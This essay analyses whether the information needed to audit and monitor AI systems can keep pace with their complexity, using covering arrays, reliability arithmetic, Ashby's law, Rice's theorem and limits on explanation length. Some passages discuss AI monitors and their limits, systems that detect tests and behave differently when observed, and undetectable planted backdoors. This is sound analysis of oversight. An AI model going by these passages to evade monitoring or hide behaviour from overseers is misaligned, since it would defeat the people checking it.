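# Whether the information needed to audit and monitor AI systems can keep pace with their complexity

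## What an overseer has to know, and how the amount can grow

An AI audit is a check, made at a particular time, of whether a stated claim about an AI system is true. Monitoring is the ongoing observation of a running system to detect specified events. Companies, regulators and outside researchers do both, partly because nobody writes out the behaviour of a modern AI system line by line. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until the system performs well, and engineers cannot tell from the numbers alone what the system will do next. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents and computes internally, and it aims to make those numbers understandable.

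The information requirement of a claim about an AI system is whatever an overseer must record, read and compute to support it. Oversight keeps pace with a growing system if that requirement grows no faster than the overseer's capacity to meet it.

Before collecting data, an auditor needs a claim to test. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "proof proposition". Its examples include whether a system's outputs carry inappropriate bias, whether anyone can reproduce its results, and whether it halts properly when a problem occurs. The parties also have to agree on whether the audit covers the model alone or also its training data and borrowed software libraries, and whether it happens before or after release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) distinguishes auditors by their access.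 Black-box auditors see only inputs and outputs, white-box auditors see the model's internals and training process, and grey-box auditors fall in between. The paper argues that auditors should monitor a system throughout its deployment and estimate the risk that it violates set constraints.

*Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) defines monitoring, in the narrower sense, as identifying and flagging output that does not meet expectations set by people rather than by the monitor. Onnes also points out that a monitor working at run time has to deal only with the inputs that occur, whereas someone who wants to know in advance what the system could ever do has to consider all possible inputs.

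That saving comes from claiming less, and how much an overseer claims matters more than almost anything else. A complete claim covers all of a system's behaviour, such as "this program never fails". A statistical claim is about how often something happens, such as "this program fails in fewer than one use in a thousand". A targeted claim is about one named property, such as "no two settings of this program combine to cause a failure".

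### A program with 30 settings

Suppose a program has 30 settings, each either on or off. How complex is it?

The complexity of a program with 30 on/off settings depends on what is counted. The program has 30 parts, 435 possible interactions between pairs of settings (30 × 29 ÷ 2), 4,060 among triples, and 2^30, or 1,073,741,824, possible configurations. Another measure is description length, the number of bits in the shortest description from which someone could reconstruct an object. The number of settings does not determine it. For example, a list of which configurations make the program fail, with one bit for each configuration, takes up about 134 megabytes. But if the program fails exactly when setting 4 is on and setting 17 is off, that rule can replace the list. Once tester and reader have agreed on the form of the rule, 11 bits are enough to specify the two settings and their values.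 Another program with 30 settings might fail in a pattern that has no short description, and the theorems on how long a completely faithful explanation must be concern such cases.

Storing, computing and reading the full list also take very different amounts of effort. Storing it is easy, because it takes up only 134 megabytes. Computing it takes 34 years at one test a second, or 12 days at a thousand a second. A person reading one result a second without sleeping would also need 34 years, and a faster computer would not shorten that.

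Someone also has to know what the right answer was. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats it as the most glaring difficulty in the field. A thousand test inputs are of little use if nobody can determine what the program should have produced for each. The easiest way around the problem is to check only for crashes, but this misses wrong answers that look normal.

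### Why eight tests cover every pair

If a tester gives up on the complete claim and checks only whether any two settings together cause a failure, eight tests are enough.

Each pair of settings has four combinations of values (off-off, off-on, on-off, on-on), so 435 pairs make 1,740 combinations to try. Each test puts all 30 settings either on or off, so it tries 435 combinations at once. Choosing tests that overlap little reduces the number needed. Mathematicians call a set of tests that includes every combination for every pair a covering array of strength two. An array of strength three does the same for triples, and so on.

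The construction is short enough to check by hand. Each of the eight tests is a row and each of the 30 settings is a column, with 0 for off and 1 for on. Every column has a 0 at the top and four 1s and three 0s in the seven places below it, and no two columns are the same. There are 35 ways to place four 1s in seven places, which is enough for 30 settings.

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off. The top row gives off-off. Each column has four 1s in seven places, so two columns have eight 1s between them and must both have a 1 in at least one row, which gives on-on. The columns differ but have equally many 1s, so each has a 1 somewhere that the other has a 0, which gives on-off and off-on.

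According to *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011), several mathematicians found this result independently around 1970 and proved that it cannot be improved, so seven tests cover at most 15 settings. *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022), the documentation of a module for the mathematics program SageMath, includes the construction as code, with a checked example of 20 settings in eight tests. The number of tests rises very slowly with the number of settings, and by the same formula 18 tests are enough for 24,310 settings.

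Whether the information requirement grows faster than the program's complexity depends on how complexity is measured and what the tests must cover. Adding another 30 settings doubles the number of parts, raises the number of pairs from 435 to 1,770, and raises the number of configurations from about a billion to about a billion billion. The number of tests needed to cover every pair rises only from eight to ten. The number needed to cover every configuration rises about a billionfold, which is much faster than the number of settings grows and exactly as fast as the number of configurations does.

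The answer can even depend on how the overseer's work is measured. When the number of settings doubles from 30 to 60, the number of pairwise tests rises by only a quarter. But recording every setting's position in every test takes 240 bits for the smaller program and 600 for the larger, so the record grows faster than the number of settings. "The requirement grows faster than complexity" is therefore neither true nor false until the speaker specifies a measure of complexity, a measure of the work and the type of claim being checked. Pessimists often count possible states, as in Ashby's law, the principle from cybernetics that a regulator needs as much variety as the disturbances it has to counter. Optimists often have a targeted claim in mind, and both can be right about the same program.

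### How many settings real faults involve

Covering every pair would be a curiosity if real faults usually needed ten settings at once. NIST researchers began to look into this in 1999, by going through failure reports and counting how many variables had to take particular values before each failure appeared. Kuhn and colleagues give the cumulative percentages for six kinds of software:

| Variables involved | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
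| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | not reported |
| 2 or fewer | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| 3 or fewer | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| 4 or fewer | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| 5 or fewer | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 or fewer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance study, while the other failures occurred naturally. A separate set of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities was simpler still, with 93% needing one variable and none needing more than three.

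Eight tests covering every pair of settings would therefore have exposed between 53% and 97% of these faults, which is a high share for so few tests but too low for an aircraft. Testing larger combinations is practical up to a point. Kuhn and colleagues report that 33 tests cover every triple among 34 on/off switches, which have 17 billion possible configurations. A tester with 30 switches can use the same tests and ignore the four extra columns. The number of tests is proportional to v^t log n, for n settings with v values each and combinations of t settings at a time. It grows only logarithmically with the number of settings but exponentially with t, so for on/off settings, increasing t by one roughly doubles the number of tests.

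NIST has stood by the finding. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though not guaranteed to find every defect. Elsewhere, NIST reports that it has never seen a failure that involved more than six factors.

One reason to discount this somewhat is that failure reports cover only failures that happened. If a tester picks configurations at random, a fault that needs two particular settings shows up one time in four, one that needs six shows up one time in 64, and one that needs 20 shows up about one time in a million. Programs could contain a fair number of 20-setting faults without many of them reaching a database. Kuhn and colleagues, who call their own data "not conclusive", also note that as testers remove the easy faults, the remaining ones may need more variables to trigger them.

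They also offer an explanation for the low numbers, and it matters for how widely the finding applies. In 7,685 conditional statements from aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer, although one depended on 19. If people write programs as chains of small conditions, faults will tend to involve few variables. A neural network instead mixes its inputs through weighted sums, layer after layer, and there seems to be no obvious reason why six should be the limit there.

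The method fails when a fault appears only under a specific combination of many settings. Suppose the program misbehaves in exactly one of the 1.07 billion configurations. Eight tests, or even eight thousand, will almost certainly miss it. To rule out every fault of this kind by testing, the tester has to run all 2^30 configurations. Even covering every combination of 29 settings out of 30 takes 2^29 tests, half of the total, as Lawrence and colleagues show. A programmer who wanted to hide a behaviour would choose this kind of trigger, and NIST's statistics on accidental faults don't apply to deliberately hidden ones.

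Yet the trigger may be a single line in the source code that compares 30 settings with a stored pattern. Someone with white-box access who can read the code could find it in an afternoon. The fault is tiny when measured by description length, but about as large as a fault in this program can be when measured by the number of black-box tests needed to find it. A white-box auditor of a neural network can see its numbers but may not be able to interpret them, so access alone does not make faults as easy to find.

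### Random checks and the 3/n rule

A statistical claim needs no knowledge of which settings interact. The tester draws configurations at random, runs them and counts the failures.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that one check passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent checks all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives about 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So if n random checks find no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that if the rate were 3/n or higher, all n checks would pass at most one time in twenty.

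This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the system. About 3,000 checks with no failures support a claim of fewer than one failure in a thousand, whether the system is a program with 30 settings, a program with 60, or a language model with a trillion parameters. This is encouraging for anyone worried about whether oversight can keep pace.

Even if random testing supports the claim that fewer than one in a thousand configurations of the 30-setting program fail, up to about a million could still fail. The number of checks needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure, so a claim of one in a billion takes about 3 billion checks. Random testing makes no sense for this program at that point, because trying every configuration once would take only 1.07 billion tests and would settle the question completely.

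The rule also assumes that the checks resemble actual use. If the tester draws all configurations with equal probability but customers mostly use a few hundred of them, the measured failure rate may be far from the rate customers experience. Kuhn and colleagues describe an application that runs for months without trouble until usage jumps, new customers arrive with odd combinations of values in their records, and trusted components begin to fail. The problem is harder with AI systems because, as Vadlamani and colleagues note, users change their behaviour in response to the system's outputs and find new uses for it after release. They also mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software recognised the official test and held emissions down only during it. A system that can distinguish tests from actual use can pass any number of checks and still have a high failure rate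 in use.

### Failure rates too small to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of arithmetic to systems whose failures kill people. Their example is a system that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets that standard runs for about 10 billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Testing one copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years. Testing ten copies side by side would take 114,000 years, and ten thousand copies 114 years. These times are for observing a single failure, which is the minimum needed for an estimate and gives a very poor one.

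Butler and Finelli then consider ways engineers had hoped to avoid this problem. One was to fix bugs as they appear, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the rate was low enough, and that the last of these would take around 340,000 years to appear.

Another was redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of the program and the majority decides. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together only about three times in a trillion executions. But independence is an assumption, and checking it means looking for joint failures, which are too rare to observe. In one of Butler and Finelli's scenarios, assuming independence makes the system look several hundred times more reliable than it is, and a century of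 testing would most likely reveal nothing wrong. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, where joint failures were common enough to count. They found more than independence predicts and rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. The same objection applies to multiplying the miss rates of two AI monitors run in series.

Butler and Finelli assumed that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies on test, which was sensible for fault-tolerant flight computers but is now dated for some software. Running a million copies in parallel is no longer absurd for such software, and would cut the testing time from 1.14 million years to a little over one year. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days are enough,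 though they add that slow systems usually need more time for each input as well. Both approaches still require testers to judge every output and to draw inputs that resemble real ones. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

The remaining option is to change the system. In *Design for Validation*, also from NASA, Johnson and Butler argue that reliability analysis is tractable only if few components interact and their interactions are simple to model, so engineers have to design for this from the start. For example, if the programmer divides the 30 settings into three groups of ten, and no group affects another, a tester can try every configuration of each group in 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 tests and support a claim about all of the program's billion configurations.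 But the tester has to know that the groups are separate. No feasible number of black-box tests can establish that, so the evidence has to come from the design or the code.

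## The argument that a monitor must match the system it watches

How much testing the 30-setting program needs depends on the claim being tested. A more ambitious argument, meant to cover every system, is that an overseer must be roughly as complex as whatever it oversees. If so, oversight could keep pace with AI only by growing in complexity as fast as AI does.

The best-known version of this argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) worked out how much variety a regulator needs. A regulator, such as a thermostat, an autopilot or a cyclist keeping upright, is anything that keeps an outcome within limits despite disturbances. Variety is the number of distinguishable possibilities. It is usually easier to measure in bits, by taking the base-2 logarithm, so 16 possibilities have a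 variety of 4 bits.

### Counting disturbances and responses

Ashby treats regulation as a game. One player, who represents the disturbances, picks a row of a table. The regulator sees that choice and picks a column. The outcome is the letter where the row and column meet.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

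A regulator that needs outcome a can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. It can also force b or c. Without γ, no outcome is available in all three rows, so the regulator can't avoid getting at least two different outcomes across them.

The result depends on no letter appearing twice in the same column of the table, which means that no single response yields the same outcome for two different disturbances. A regulator with four responses can therefore bring at most four disturbances to the same outcome. If there are 16 disturbances, at least 16 ÷ 4 = 4 outcomes remain.

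For example, suppose disturbances push a dial up by anything from 0 to 15 steps, and the regulator can push it back by 0, 4, 8 or 12. At best, the regulator can leave the dial between 0 and 3. It would need 16 different responses to return the dial to 0 every time. Subtracting the 2 bits of response from the 4 bits of disturbance leaves at least 2 bits of variation in the outcome.

Under the law of requisite variety, V_O ≥ V_D − V_R, where V_D, V_R and V_O are the varieties of disturbances, responses and outcomes in bits. Ashby points out that no new device or circuit could overturn the law, because it concerns only how someone can fill in a rectangular table.

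He also proves a version for disturbances that differ in how often they occur. It uses entropy, the average uncertainty about something in bits. Write H(D), H(R) and H(E) for the entropies of disturbance, response and outcome, and H_R(D) for the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once the response is known. The premise becomes H_R(E) ≥ H_R(D), meaning that, given the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then:

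H(R) + H(E) ≥ H(R) + H_R(E) ≥ H(R) + H_R(D) = H(D) + H_D(R)

Subtracting H(R) gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R). If the regulator follows a fixed rule, the disturbance determines the response, so H_D(R) is zero and the minimum for H(E) is H(D) − H(R). With 16 equally likely disturbances and four equally likely responses, the minimum is again 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

If one disturbance occurs 85% of the time and the other 15 occur 1% of the time each, H(D) is about 1.2 bits, and the entropy version no longer limits what a regulator with 2 bits of response could achieve. But all 16 disturbances still occur eventually, and they lead to at least four different outcomes. An overseer worried about rare disasters should therefore be careful with averages such as entropy.

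A regulator can also counter disturbances only to the extent that information about them reaches it. One of Ashby's exercises concerns a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter, for a total of 576,000 bits. That is under 6% of the 10 million bits a day he would need for complete regulation. Even with complete intelligence about the enemy, he could dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. A person monitoring AI agents is in much the same position, because someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, however many agents are at work.

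### What a shutdown does to the law

Switching a system off is a response that violates the premise. Suppose the 16-row table gets a fifth column headed "off". Every entry in it is the same, because the system does nothing, so the operator can bring all 16 disturbances to one outcome without knowing which occurred. In Ashby's version of the law for tables with repeated outcomes, the minimum falls by another log₂ k bits if an outcome can occur k times in a column. Here k is 16, so log₂ k is 4, which removes all of the original 4 bits.

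The price is the system's usefulness, since a system that is always off does no work for anybody.

Selective shutdown needs fewer responses. If the operator can accept the results of 12 of the 16 disturbances, the only responses needed are to leave the system running or switch it off. That choice is 1 bit, and would be even with a million disturbances. Most AI monitors work more like this, since they raise an alarm and do not correct each disturbance separately. But something has to recognise the four bad cases, which could take almost no computing or years of it, and Ashby's law doesn't cover that work. The law therefore gives a minimum for the number of different responses, and the information requirement can be far above it.

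A shutdown also has to have the same result in every row, but switching off an autopilot in a storm exposes the aircraft to the gusts, and switching off an AI agent after it has transferred money doesn't bring the money back.

### Large systems with few kinds of disturbance

In his chapter on very large systems, Ashby argues that the difficulty of regulating a system depends on the variety of the disturbances, which tends to rise with size but need not. If the regulator's capacity is fixed, his law of requisite variety puts an absolute limit on what it can achieve. The remaining options are to lower the standard, enlarge the regulator, or discover that the disturbances are less varied than they looked because they depend on one another or repeat.

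His example of repetition is a heated water bath that is subject to three disturbances: a cold draught, warm sunshine, or a cold object dropped in. A year might bring 400 disturbances, in any order. There are 3^400 possible sequences, a number with 191 digits, and the correct responses need at least as much variety. A machine with three rules, one for each disturbance, can produce the right sequence every time, whether it runs for one year or ten. The total information it handles grows in proportion to the number of disturbances, but it still needs only three rules.

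Three rules are enough here only because the right response to a draught doesn't depend on earlier events. Similarly, an overseer can handle an AI system's actions one at a time only if the right response to each action doesn't depend on the others. Many small steps, each harmless on its own, can add up to a harmful plan, so a monitor with a rule for each type of step may miss it.

### A model that can leave almost everything out

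Conant and Ashby (1970) went further in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The theorem is much weaker than the title, which seems to imply that an overseer must contain a copy of what it oversees. That requirement would be a serious problem for anyone overseeing a large neural network.

The theorem concerns a set S of events in the system, a set R of responses by the regulator, and a set Z of outcomes that the events and responses jointly determine. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from S to R, a rule that assigns exactly one response to each event.

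The proof starts by assuming that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, so the regulator could not have been optimal. All the responses it uses for a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping one of those responses and dropping the others doesn't change the outcome, and it leaves a mapping from events to responses.

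Conant and Ashby call this mapping a model. Their abstract describes the regulator as "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means a one-to-one match, but their proof allows many events to map to one response. In the dial example, the regulator can treat positions 0 to 3 alike, 4 to 7 alike, and so on. Its model keeps 2 of the 4 bits and is still optimal for a regulator with four responses. Similarly, someone who knows only whether two numbers are odd or even can always tell whether their product is odd or even.

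A shutdown is the extreme case. If "off" always gives the same outcome, the entropy of the outcomes is zero, and the simplest optimal regulator assigns "off" to every event. This regulator counts as a model of the system even though it contains no information about the system.

Low entropy is also an odd definition of success, because a regulator that crashes the aircraft every time has constant outcomes. Conant and Ashby discuss an alternative, in which a regulator succeeds if every outcome is in a set of good ones, but the theorem uses entropy. They also assume that the frequencies of events in the system stay constant. If these change slowly, the mapping has to change with them. This may be the most useful part of the paper for AI, since developers update their systems often and a monitor that suited one version may not suit the next.

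Researchers still use these ideas. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* re-examines the 1970 article using modern information theory and presents today's research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities for AI safety, invokes Ashby's law. But anyone who cites the law to argue that a particular AI monitor will fail has to show that its premise holds, namely that no available response, including a shutdown, brings many disturbances to the same acceptable outcome.

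### Yampolskiy's case against monitoring

In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) argues that nobody can fully monitor advanced AI. His definition of monitoring includes both watching for events and predicting a system's advanced capabilities and unsafe effects before they appear.

Yampolskiy's formal definition starts with a system A, its possible inputs I, its possible outputs O, and a set U of potential advanced capabilities within O. Monitorability is the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which of these capabilities will appear. He writes it as a function M(A): I → P(U), where P(U) is the power set of U, the set of all its subsets. (The journal version prints an input as i ⊆ I, which would be a set of inputs. He surely means a single input, i ∈ I, as printed in the preprint, Yampolskiy (2023), *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*.) He argues that the power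 set shows how hard it is to anticipate every possible combination of capabilities, and this contributes to the case that perfect monitoring is impossible.

With 20 capabilities, the power set has 2^20 = 1,048,576 members, one for each possible combination. Identifying one combination takes only 20 bits, a yes or no for each capability. An auditor who can test for each capability separately therefore needs 20 tests, and a twenty-first capability adds one test while doubling the number of combinations. The system shows just one combination on any given input, so the auditor doesn't have to check the others.

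The exponential growth in combinations matters only if the combinations need separate checks. For example, finding software flaws and holding long conversations might each be harmless, but together they might let a system talk an employee into installing something dangerous. If such interactions are common and follow no pattern, checking 20 capabilities one by one won't be enough to judge the danger. But if the dangerous combinations are mostly pairs, there are only 190 pairs to consider. Yampolskiy doesn't argue that AI capabilities interact in the worst possible way, and this doesn't follow from the definition alone.

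The definition also involves another exponential, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. A prompt of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000^100 forms, a number with 470 digits. The function has to be right for all of them, so the claim is about complete coverage of the inputs. Yampolskiy himself allows that people may be able to predict the development of specific capabilities.

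A better argument in the same paper is that nobody has the list of 20. Yampolskiy quotes Ganguli and colleagues, who note that a capability can stay unknown until someone happens to enter an input that reveals it. Other researchers have replied that supposedly sudden capabilities had measurable precursors in smaller models. Yampolskiy answers that this doesn't help with capabilities nobody tests for, and he seems to be right.

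### Rice's theorem

Computability theory, which studies what programs can and cannot compute, supplies a proven impossibility result. Yampolskiy cites a related result by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, who concluded that an observer cannot always tell, from inspecting and monitoring a robot's program, whether the robot will always obey a given set of rules.

The general result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It applies to any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

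To see why, suppose someone had a perfect checker for the property "never sends the message FIRE". For any program P, we could write a program Q that runs P and then sends FIRE if P finishes. Q sends FIRE exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The theorem rules out a single method that works on all programs. Programmers can still settle the question for particular programs, and they often do. Anyone who reads a ten-line program and finds no instruction for sending messages can be sure it won't send FIRE. A checker may also answer "don't know". If the overseer refuses to run any program that gets this answer, the checker can be completely safe, though some harmless programs will be rejected.

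Developers can also design programs so that they can be checked. If a programming language allows only loops with a fixed number of repetitions, every program in it finishes, and the trick with P and Q no longer works. Similarly, a language model producing one word always finishes, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input's length is limited, someone could in principle check every case. The obstacle is then the 470-digit number of cases, not Rice's theorem. An AI agent that can write files, run code and continue without a step limit is closer to the general case that the theorem covers.

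The theorem also can't show by itself that oversight gets harder as systems grow, because it applied just as much to the programs of the 1950s. A related result does involve growth. Suppose an overseer wants to know which of all the programs up to n bits long ever finish. There are nearly 2^(n+1) of them, but knowing how many finish, a number that fits in n + 1 bits, would be enough to settle every case. The overseer could run all the programs side by side until that many had finished, and the rest never would. The information the overseer needs therefore grows by only one bit each time n increases by one, but no general method can compute it, and the waiting time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

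### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through it step by step. Some systems may be irreducible even though every step is simple. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that simplified models of an advanced AI system could miss crucial parts of its behaviour.

Peter Park uses this idea to argue against interpretability in his essay *The limited upside of interpretability*. If the behaviour of a capable AI system is computationally irreducible, the only way to find out what the system will do is to run it, even for someone who knows what its parts do. Researchers could then explain many components and still be unable to predict the behaviour that worries them.

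The argument is strong against the hope of predicting all of a network's future behaviour from its internals, but weaker against targeted claims. One of Wolfram's standard examples, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Starting from one black cell, the pattern looks random, and nobody has found a shortcut for computing the centre cell's colour after a given number of steps. Yet after 1,000 steps, every cell more than 1,000 places from the start must still be white, because black can spread by only one place per step. An irreducible process can therefore have some properties that are easy to predict. Even if a network is irreducible, it remains an open question whether "this model won't help build a weapon" is more like a claim about the centre cell or one about the distant cells.

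If running the system is the only way to learn what it will do on a given input, learning this takes one run. An overseer with as much computing power as the operator could make a trial run of every action before allowing it. This doubles the total computation, but the computation needed for oversight grows no faster than the system's own. Like any test, a trial run is of little use if it differs from real operation, for instance in how other people react, or if the system can tell the two apart.

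### When the monitor is an AI system too

Many of Yampolskiy's reasons are about human limits. People react more slowly than computers, can't follow trillions of agents, and may not understand what they see. These limits matter less when AI systems do the monitoring. A monitor running on similar hardware can react about as fast as the system it watches, and its owner can run more copies as the number of agents rises. Investigators of a 2026 incident involving about 1,200 agents used AI systems to read the agents' records. Ashby considered the same step in 1956, when he wrote that whoever is responsible for handling repeated disturbances can either do the regulating or build a machine that does it for them.

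Yampolskiy expects this reply and maintains that high monitorability is impossible for AI monitors too. Some of the limits remain. Rice's theorem applies to every algorithm, including a neural network running on a computer. An AI monitor can try far more inputs than a person, but it cannot try them all or certify that its list of capabilities is complete. A system that behaves differently under observation may do so whether the observer is a person or an AI.

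Yampolskiy also describes a result by Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's output. Whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect without a secret key. In some constructions, this holds even with full access to the model's code. A faster monitor would not remove this limit, because it does not depend on human cognition. But the result covers backdoors planted on purpose with a particular technique, and it is no reason to think that ordinary training makes anything equally hard to detect.

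Yampolskiy argues that if a monitor has to be more intelligent than the system it watches, people may lose control of the monitor instead, and developers may end up in a race between monitors and monitored systems. He quotes several proposals by Alexey Turchin for avoiding this. One is a simple neural network that looks only for changes in the main system's patterns of data flow. Another is to give several copies of the main system the same task, with small variations, and to switch them off if they reach radically different conclusions. But the copies are likely to share mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that they are right.

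Yampolskiy's pessimism depends heavily on a claim in his conclusion that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones but not the other way round. If this were always true, every monitor would need a more capable monitor above it, and each one added would be harder for a person to check. He offers no proof, and in some proof systems a weak checker can verify the answers of a much stronger machine. If each monitor could be a tenth of the size of what it watches, a whole chain of them would add only a ninth to the size of the original system, and the last few would be small enough for a person to read.

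## How long a completely faithful explanation must be

An explanation of an AI system is faithful if it agrees with the system's behaviour, and completely faithful if it agrees on every input, which is the most an overseer could ask for. If the length of a completely faithful explanation had to grow faster than the system itself, complete claims about large AI systems would soon be out of reach for any overseer, human or machine. Two recent sets of theorems deal with this length, but neither proves that explanations must fall further and further behind.

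### The shortest program that prints an object

How short a description can be depends on what counts as a description. Mathematicians often count only computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The string 01 repeated a million times has two million characters, but a one-line program prints it, so its complexity is low.

The choice of programming language makes little difference to an object's complexity. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another with the help of a translator, and the translator's length is the same for every program. Switching languages therefore changes every object's complexity by at most a constant.

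Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs with fewer than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string whose complexity exceeds a million bits. But that program would itself be a description of the string shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. In practice, compressing a file gives only an upper limit on its complexity, because a better method might always compress it further.

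The conditional version, C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. If y is x written backwards, C(y|x) is tiny, even if x is a novel.

### An inequality between performance and explanation

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) uses conditional complexity to prove a lower limit on the length of a completely faithful explanation. The paper defines AI broadly, as any computer procedure that turns inputs into outputs, with or without random numbers. This includes chatbots and image generators. Q(y|x) denotes the probability that the system gives output y on input x.

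They measure performance by perplexity, which is 1/Q(y|x) for a correct output y. Its logarithm to base 2 is in bits. A system that gives the correct answer with probability 1/8 has a log perplexity of 3 bits, and one that always gives it has a log perplexity of zero, so lower is better. (Researchers often divide by the length of the output, but Suzuki and Wang do not.)

Suzuki and Wang define a completely faithful explanation as a text from which a fixed program, called the interpretation function, can calculate the probability of every output to any desired precision. This rules out arbitrary labels such as serial numbers, which could distinguish one model from all others but don't allow anyone to work out how it behaves. Suzuki and Wang assume that a very long explanation is no use to a human reader, but they don't otherwise define what people can understand. Shortness is therefore necessary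 but not sufficient for an explanation to be understandable.

The last ingredient is the complexity of the task, which they measure by the average of C(y|x) over inputs and correct outputs. If an explanation e has |e| characters and each character takes at most L bits, the theorem is:

average of −log Q(y|x) + average of [L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1)] ≥ average of C(y|x) + c

The constant c is negative and depends on the interpretation function and the programming language, but not on the AI system. The explanation e needs to cover only the system's behaviour on the input x. An explanation of the whole system covers every x, so the same limit applies to it. Suzuki and Wang call the result a quadrilemma, because a complex task, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness cannot all occur together.

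The proof consists of writing a program that prints the correct answer y to a question x. The program contains the explanation and uses it to calculate the probability that the AI system gives each possible answer. It then lays the answers end to end along a line from 0 to 1, giving each a stretch as long as its probability. A binary number can identify the correct answer's stretch. If that answer has probability 1/8, the number needs about 3 digits, and in general −log Q(y|x) + 4 digits are enough.

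This program prints y when given x, so by definition it cannot be shorter than C(y|x). The inequality follows once the program's overhead is counted. The term 2 log(L|e| + 1) covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the number begins, and the constant covers the code that reads them. The inequality holds for every question and answer, so it also holds on average.

Suppose the correct output has a complexity of 10,000 bits, the system's log perplexity is 200 bits, and the explanation uses 7 bits per character. Ignoring the constant, the explanation has to supply the other 9,800 bits, which takes about 1,400 characters (1,397 if the logarithmic term is included). A worse system, with a log perplexity of 9,000 bits, could satisfy the inequality with a shorter explanation of about 140 characters.

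### How much the inequality demands

An explanation of 1,400 characters is about 300 words and takes little more than a minute to read, so it is hardly beyond human understanding. The example isn't unusually easy, either. A program can always print an output by containing a copy of it, so C(y|x), and therefore the length of the explanation a single output requires, is never much larger than the length of the output itself. This limit barely changes if a new model has a hundred times as many parameters but writes answers of the same length.

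The theorem gives a stronger result if many inputs are treated as one. A system might have memorised a telephone directory of a million random ten-digit numbers. Each number has a complexity of about 33 bits, so the theorem sets almost no minimum length for an explanation of one answer. But if someone asks for the entire directory at once, the correct output has a complexity of about 33 million bits, and any completely faithful explanation needs about 4.7 million characters. The required length therefore grows as a system learns more unrelated facts, but only in proportion to their number.

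The theorem sets a weaker lower limit on the length of an explanation when the system's outputs are noisy. Suppose the task is to produce 10,000 random coin flips. A typical correct output has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, as in the worked example. But even the best possible system gives each sequence a probability of only 1 in 2^10,000, so its log perplexity is also 10,000 bits. The two terms cancel, and the inequality sets no lower limit. This is the right result, because "flip a fair coin 10,000 times" is a short and completely faithful explanation of that system.

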